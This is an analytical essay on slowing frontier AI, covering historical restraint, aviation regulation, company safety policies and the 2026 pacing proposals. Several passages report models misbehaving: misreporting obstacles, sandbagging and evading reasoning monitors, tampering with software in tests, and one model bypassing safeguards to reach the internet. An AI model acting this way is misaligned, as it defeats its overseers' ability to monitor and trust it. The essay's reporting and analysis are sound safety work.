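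He also considers an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right.

In ChinaTalk's discussion, Jasmine Sun gave more weight to the Hugging Face attack. She said it changed the minds of many journalists who had told her for years that safety researchers' fears were speculative or came only from artificial tests. Nathan Lambert doubted how much the public cared, and Sun agreed that AI was not yet among the issues that decide most people's votes.

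Independent confirmation also seems to make warnings more persuasive. In November 2026, evaluators from METR who had examined Anthropic's private data estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it used to. The forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project then moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz complains that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had been saying much the same about themselves. But people have reason to discount companies' claims about their own products.

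The effect on legislation is real but easy to overstate. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. But Senator Bernie Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence on September 3, before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released Astra the same day. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill later that month, and it has not become law.

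Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reports that more than 100 British parliamentarians were asking for binding rules on the most advanced systems by December 2025. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Such bills, which individual members introduce without government backing, very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

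Campaigners can also overstate public support. When the Future of Life Institute launched the 2025 statement, it published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow from the 5% figure, because someone can want regulation without wanting developers to stop. The relevant figure is 64%, which is still a majority.

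A deliberate slowdown matters more if AI progress won't soon slow on its own. Christiano said that progress cannot continue at its current pace indefinitely, but that there is "really no evidence" it will slow in the next four years (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

### Do people build everything they can?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that the world does not pursue most possible technologies and often slows even valuable ones. Many people in AI think instead that a feasible and valuable technology will arrive whatever anyone decides, and that warnings are therefore irrelevant. Grace's examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from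 the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone has tried to clone a human being, even though no treaty binds every country.

Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology. She also criticises the habit of treating every pressure as unlimited, which makes a temporary delay seem worthless. A temporary delay to AI could give safety researchers the time they need.

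One of her arguments is that developers have no reason to build a superintelligence that would probably destroy everyone, including them. But this depends on what developers believe. Those who expect to control a superintelligence will also expect to gain enormously from it, and several do.

Among the restrained technologies Grace describes, nuclear power could have supplied much of the world's electricity, and the strep vaccine might have saved many lives. The usual objection to Grace, that the restrained technologies promised much less than AI does, therefore applies less to them than to human cloning, which few people want. Electricity companies could burn coal and gas instead of using nuclear power, and the people a vaccine would have saved had little influence over the regulator. Restraint depends on how much the people making the decision expect to gain, and whether they can get something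 similar another way. Some of Grace's examples are also evidence of the danger of excessive caution, since the delay to the vaccine probably led to deaths.

### Four cases of restraint and one failure

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that researchers might accidentally create bacteria with new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from cancer-causing viruses. No one is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. For some experiments they required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

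This is the closest precedent for careful development. The halt lasted about seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment, and the field went on to produce insulin and many other drugs. But most of the researchers were academics who depended on public grants, so the American government could enforce the precautions by making them a condition of funding. It has less of this leverage over AI companies, which raise their money from investors and customers.

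Restraint has lasted longer over heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations inherit. Scientists at a 2015 summit in Washington declared that using it to create a child would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, hoping to protect them from HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime. The scientists' declaration did not stop He, but the reaction to his work discouraged others from openly following him.

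The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which a large industry produced for uses such as refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted for years. In early March 1988 it told American senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts, but later that month, after a scientific panel reported further ozone loss, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and later paid poorer countries to switch. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

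DuPont could change course partly because it expected to sell the replacements. Many were not ready in 1987, and the prospect of binding limits gave companies a reason to develop them. A law can therefore help create the substitutes that make complying with it tolerable. But the treaty came 13 years after the first warning, much longer than Christiano thinks the world has with AI.

Mirror bacteria do not exist yet. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them, and natural predators might be unable to digest them. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* warned that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and asked others not to create them unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror life and gave it up, but the technology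 was at least ten years away, and it is too early to know whether the restraint will last.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian work. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors later exposed the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

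The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, because its leaders thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but kept its biological weapons programme. Without inspections, neither side could reassure the other, and according to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who defected, people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were also cheating.

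### How AI compares

The table compares the cases on the same five features. The entries are rough judgements, and the last row describes AI at the end of 2026.

| Technology | Expected profit | Military value | Who could do it | Ease of detection | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Unclear then, large later | Possible | Few laboratories, soon many | Low, though most researchers published | Safer versions of the experiments |
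| Heritable gene editing | Modest | Low | Many laboratories | Low before a birth | Embryo screening, for most families |
| CFCs | Moderate | Low | A small number of producers | High for large releases | Other chemicals |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | Low, because they would be hard to control | Nobody yet | Low | Mirror molecules from chemical synthesis |
| Biological weapons | None | High in Soviet eyes | Many states | Very low | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
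| Frontier AI | Very high | High | A few companies and states | Moderate for large training runs, low for research | Narrower or weaker AI, in part |

Five famous cases are too few to show how much each feature matters, but they are evidence against some simple theories. People can show restraint even when violations are hard to detect, since researchers kept to the 1974 moratorium although they could have broken it in private. Having a substitute does not guarantee restraint, since the Soviet Union did not hold back even though it already had nuclear weapons. In all four cases of restraint, the people who held back gave up little profit or could earn it another way, and they did not think they were giving an enemy a military advantage.

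AI meets neither condition. Before Anthropic's shares began trading, reports suggested the company could be worth nearly $2 trillion, and Nolan puts the value OpenAI was seeking at more than $1 trillion. Armed forces want AI for cyberattacks, intelligence and weapons. In these respects, AI is a harder case than any of the four successes, so Grace's examples show that restraint is possible but not that it is likely for AI.

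More encouragingly, only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, just as a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. But training is harder to detect than CFC production, because scientists can measure CFCs in the air far from the factory. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but a satellite cannot show whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors might adapt methods from arms control to find out.

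Supporters of the 2025 statement think a substitute for superintelligence already exists. They want developers to build controllable AI tools for medicine, energy and education instead. If such tools could provide most of the benefits, a ban would mean giving up much less, and companies could still make money. This is probably their best answer to the objection that AI is too valuable to restrain. It is less persuasive to a company that wants to automate all research, or to a government that fears an enemy will get superintelligence first.

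Technologies also differ in how much damage a single breach can do. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted, and the ozone layer continued to recover. Restrictions can survive breaches like these. If one uncontrollable superintelligence would be enough for a catastrophe, a ban on it would have to work nearly every time. Limits on ordinary frontier models could tolerate some cheating, because a small breach would only shorten the delay they create.

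### What regulation did for air travel

Governments have regulated dangerous technologies more often than they have stopped them, and commercial aviation has one of the best safety records among the regulated ones. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that between 1968 and 1977, a passenger boarding a commercial flight somewhere in the world had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 97% lower.

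Regulation was only one reason flying became safer. Airlines bought more reliable engines partly because they were cheaper to run, and aircraft makers had their own reasons to avoid crashes. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, then required large jets to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Such crashes became rarer, but some airlines had begun to fit the device before the rule made the others do so.

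Comparing countries helps separate the effect of regulation from that of technology. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that the risk of death between 2018 and 2022 was about 36 times higher in the least safe group of countries than in the safest. Airlines in both groups can buy the same aircraft, so better aircraft cannot explain the gap. But besides stronger regulators, the safest countries tend to have richer airlines, better airports and more experienced crews. Regulation probably accounts for a substantial share of the long fall in deaths, but this evidence is not enough to estimate a percentage.

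In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Airlines competed much harder, and flying continued to get safer. Financial pressure can still erode safety, as the economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, particularly small ones, tended to have more accidents. But rules that apply to every company can limit the damage, and AI companies that ask for regulation hope it would do the same in their industry.

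Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes. Investigators could recover the wreckage and flight recorders, and the next aircraft could be safer. AI regulators could learn the same way from incidents like the Hugging Face attack, provided independent investigators get the records, but nobody could learn from a disaster that ended human control.

A regulator can also depend too heavily on the company it supervises. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Most other major aviation authorities grounded the model before the American regulator did, and it stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months.

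## Have AI companies kept safety promises that cost them?

Frontier developers do most of the checking of their own models, much as Boeing's employees did for the 737 MAX. For years almost no laws governed how AI developers handled catastrophic risks, so their own promises were the main restraint. The most informative cases are those in which a company gave something up to keep a promise.

### The White House commitments of 2023

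In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to look for dangerous faults in their models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The administration called this "a critical step" in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, but it set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises.

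Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies. Keeping the original wording, they divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each item that its own published documents showed it had done by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, the average company 53% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores.

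Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. This is one of the more expensive commitments, but a company might keep it in secret because describing its defences could help a thief. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company with a low score may have done the work without disclosing it. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off, and some commitments made little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models.

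The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. Wang and colleagues did not use leaks, press reports or outside tests, so a company could get a point for a practice that it described well but followed poorly. In 2026 OpenAI, the top scorer, had working monitors but left them off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The scores also don't show whether a company changed its behaviour because of a promise, so they are better evidence of how open it was than of whether it gave anything up.

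In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published grades from a panel of outside experts, who judged the companies' safety practices and how open the companies were about them. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five others, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, got a D or slightly lower. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable AI. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and chose what to grade, but the experts gave the grades.

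### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further than the White House commitments in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was a set of if-then commitments, or promises to add stated safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to wait until a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 was ready before going ahead.

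When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said the policy had pushed staff to build better classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. The company turned on its Level 3 protections in May 2025. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the first version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had done so by early 2026 and that lawmakers had borrowed the idea. This is the best evidence for a race to the top, although rivals copied a type of document, which is easier than copying a pause in development.

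Level 3 took money and effort, but Anthropic describes the burden as reasonable. The company also changed its policy along the way. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, about a week before it turned on Level 3, it decided that the security standard for that level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that terrorists were more likely to get help by tricking the model than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That may be right, but the policy did not bind Anthropic tightly if the company could rewrite a standard days before having to meet it.

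The promise to pause also had an exception from the start. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach one of the dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

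### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic replaced the promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the problem in the race models.

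Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the promise before it had to choose between safety and its position. It had met the earlier requirements, and it changed the policy when it saw that it might not be able to meet later ones. One later requirement was security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody can achieve this at present and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safety levels so that they were easy to reach, but it says it chose not to.

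The collective-action argument depends largely on how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals, as does the argument that someone else will build AI anyway. It also depends on how long a pause would last, and it leaves out the effect a pause would have on everyone else. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. A report that the risk is unacceptable is unlikely to get the same reaction if the company keeps selling the model.

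The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own obligations include keeping the Level 3 protections and publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering important models used inside the company as well as those on sale. It also publishes safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". Security against theft by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could loosen if rivals were careless, and it now starts with looser ones that it will tighten if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

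### Promises that depend on rivals

The promises about competitors are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | To make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
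| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | To reduce risk at least as much as those rivals do | Yes, until it matches them |
| One rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix includes no promise to delay when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. This is the dangerous situation in the race models, and probably the most likely one. But Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover. Its six-week training delay in November seems to be such a case, since OpenAI and Google were only months away.

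The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July it added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company is near or past this threshold. Even so, the promise in the first row would lapse as soon as a rival drew close.

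Conditional promises can still be useful. Suppose OpenAI adopted the second row word for word. If both companies were careful, their promises could keep them careful, as in a stag hunt, and neither would lose by it. But if both were careless, neither would have to change to keep its word. Each company also needs good evidence about the other's safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

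Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They agree with critics that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, that some people have lost trust in its commitments, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They also complain that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work. An outsider has to review a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps to oversee the company asks for a review. They argue that if regulation is the only solution to the collective problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for it.

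Comparing Anthropic's options changed their minds. The company could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the danger its models added. Or it could publish more about the risks and admit that it was unlikely to pause. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous capability, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

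Williams and Freund's case is strongest if a pause would have had to be long. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause briefly, such as for two months, after a model reached a dangerous capability. It could have used that time to publish the evidence and ask rivals and governments to respond. Its later six-week delay suggests that it could have managed a pause of about that length. Williams and Freund propose other firm commitments that would burden a company little, such as a minimum level of staff or money for the safety goals.

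OpenAI had already added an exception to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

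Under the two companies' clauses, one careless developer could free both from their stricter standards without either breaking a promise. Anthropic will match its rivals if all the leading ones are careful, and OpenAI may loosen its rules if one of them is not. This is plausible because xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies are also training large models.

### Models that companies held back

In 2026 companies also gave up some sales for safety. Anthropic offered the full hacking abilities of Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, OpenAI and Google restricted their most capable hacking models in similar ways, so businesses can buy only slightly less capable ones.

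This restraint was real, but it probably cost the companies less than it seems. Anthropic still earned money from Claude Fable, a version of Mythos it sold to the public with more safeguards. It could also use the full model for its own research, so withholding it from customers did not stop development. When all three leading companies restrict the same ability, none of them loses many customers to the others. That is how a race to the top should work, although the companies also had reason to fear the government, which had taken Anthropic's best models off the market in June.

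OpenAI's pause in August disrupted development itself and delayed even its largest planned training run. But OpenAI paused only after the Hugging Face attack, and it released its most capable model yet in early September. A company gives up less by pausing briefly soon after it finishes a new model than by holding back the model itself.

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest case of a company holding back a finished product. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done badly in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for this and for its earlier pauses. But he worries that a private company alone decides whether to release a potentially dangerous product,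 because a less careful company, or OpenAI under more pressure, could choose to release it.

After the cancellation, OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's own tests found that the new model was about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra in most respects but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He takes the similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects alignment to become harder and tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI did keep a worse model from customers and lost a month or two of sales of an improved one, but the replacement was not clearly safer than the model already on sale.

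### The release of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it called the model the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company strengthened its controls after realising that Astra might be Critical, and paused any work that did not comply with them. The promise therefore had some effect, but OpenAI itself judged which safeguards were adequate.

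OpenAI defended the release mainly by arguing that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and its monitors flagged Astra for serious misconduct about half as often as Sol. Astra was also harder to trick into giving dangerous help. OpenAI voluntarily took on a continuing expense by adding a system that watches for misconduct whenever customers' copies of Astra use tools, which it says takes a significant amount of computing power.

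The same documents contain reasons for doubt. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI's researchers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI replies that these results came mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall. This is a fair point about what Astra usually does, but the monitors are there for the rare case when a model's aims are bad, and they might miss it.

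Outside testers at Apollo Research, who had early access to Astra, were less confident than OpenAI. They found that Astra often recognised that it was being tested, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is "the world's most intelligent* (2026). Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

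The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Astra took malicious actions in simulated environments, such as tampering with software that other people rely on. It did so in as many as 12% of runs when its instructions left unclear whether it was allowed to use the internet. The figure comes from a critic's post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, and describes one of the harder situations, so it is not an estimate of how often Astra misbehaves for customers. The critic adds that Astra did no better than Sol on two of the categories of misconduct that OpenAI's monitors flag. This could mean that OpenAI trained away particular faults without removing their cause, or that the training worked best on the worst faults.

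OpenAI released Astra in short stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got it first and that paying customers would get a version without its most powerful hacking abilities within days. A few days might reveal a common fault, but not one that appears once in a million tasks.

Something similar had happened in April with GPT-5.5, when the British institute's experts found a way round all of the model's safeguards against cyberattacks in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly verify the final version before the release, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports. In both cases OpenAI invited outside testers and went ahead when they could not confirm that the model was safe. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had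 never promised to wait for their approval.

### The Accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the Accord is about frontier AI in general. Trump had ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

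The Accord fits on one page and commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
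4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

If OpenAI had had such an internal team before the Hugging Face attack, the team might have noticed that the monitors were off. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no single testing method. The Accord also does not require a company to withhold a model that an auditor finds unsafe.

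The Accord creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The signatories accept only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The Accord could still have some indirect legal effect, because such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. A court deciding whether a developer had been negligent might ask why it had no outside auditor when its competitors had promised to hire one.

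The Accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments and easier to check, because an outsider can find out whether a company has an auditor and a board committee. Like them, it gives the same terms to companies in very different businesses, which Wang and colleagues identified as a mistake. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so an audit of its own models would cover little of its influence on AI. Some signatories will also have to change little. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, and Anthropic's policy already provided for a yearly outside review of whether the company follows its own procedures.

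Two months after the signing, the main result was a timetable. Officials met representatives of the six companies on December 3, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House said they had agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from getting into systems unexpectedly. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The Accord sets no penalty for missing these dates, though a company that does so will face embarrassment.

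## Can the leading companies slow down by themselves?

The Accord does not limit how fast a company may improve its models. In the summer of 2026, people inside the companies began to ask for pacing, which would set such a limit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

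### What the employees asked for

The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet had a way to slow everyone down. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

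Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports 1,224 signatories shortly after publication. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. An early count found 546 names from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff as listed on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). Musk's company was absent. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, perhaps because they feared for their careers.

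The signatories disagreed about what should come next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who writes as viemccoy opposed stopping. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to plan for one. Nate Soares complained that the letter played down the danger, and argued that better security and oversight would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the letter's vagueness was deliberate and let more people sign. That vagueness also makes the signatures weak evidence of support for any particular limit.

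In August, the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, examined the letter's reasoning in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The paper found some support for the claim that companies were close to automating AI research. The length of the software tasks that models could complete, measured by how long a person would need, was doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's models also far outperformed two human researchers who had a similar amount of time to work on an open problem in AI safety. The evidence that automation was already speeding up progress was less clear. Anthropic's own tests suggested that it was, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI did not. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which strengthened the case for a speed-up.

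Fist and colleagues found the word "pacing" too vague to guide policy and proposed a conditional version. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute from that research to building new applications of existing AI or making further automation safer. Under this proposal, capabilities might still improve much faster than they did in the summer of 2026.

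They also wanted policies that would not put more careful companies at a disadvantage. A voluntary slowdown is likely to disadvantage those companies, since they are the most likely to volunteer.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei proposed three steps for pacing frontier AI development. In the first, each frontier company would give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff.

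In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps need not come in order, but Amodei considers evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing. The role he describes for them does not include the power to stop a training run, so they could expose a broken promise but not prevent one.

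*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Altman went furthest, promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, as Alberto reports. Hassabis's support may have committed Google to little, since Fist and colleagues had described him in August as the former chief executive of Google DeepMind.

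### What the companies did next

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. He also announced the six-week delay in pretraining and a new restriction on research. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. He calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer.

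OpenAI also slowed down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases. On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman called for shared safety standards and for limits, which would change over time, on how intelligent superintelligence may become.

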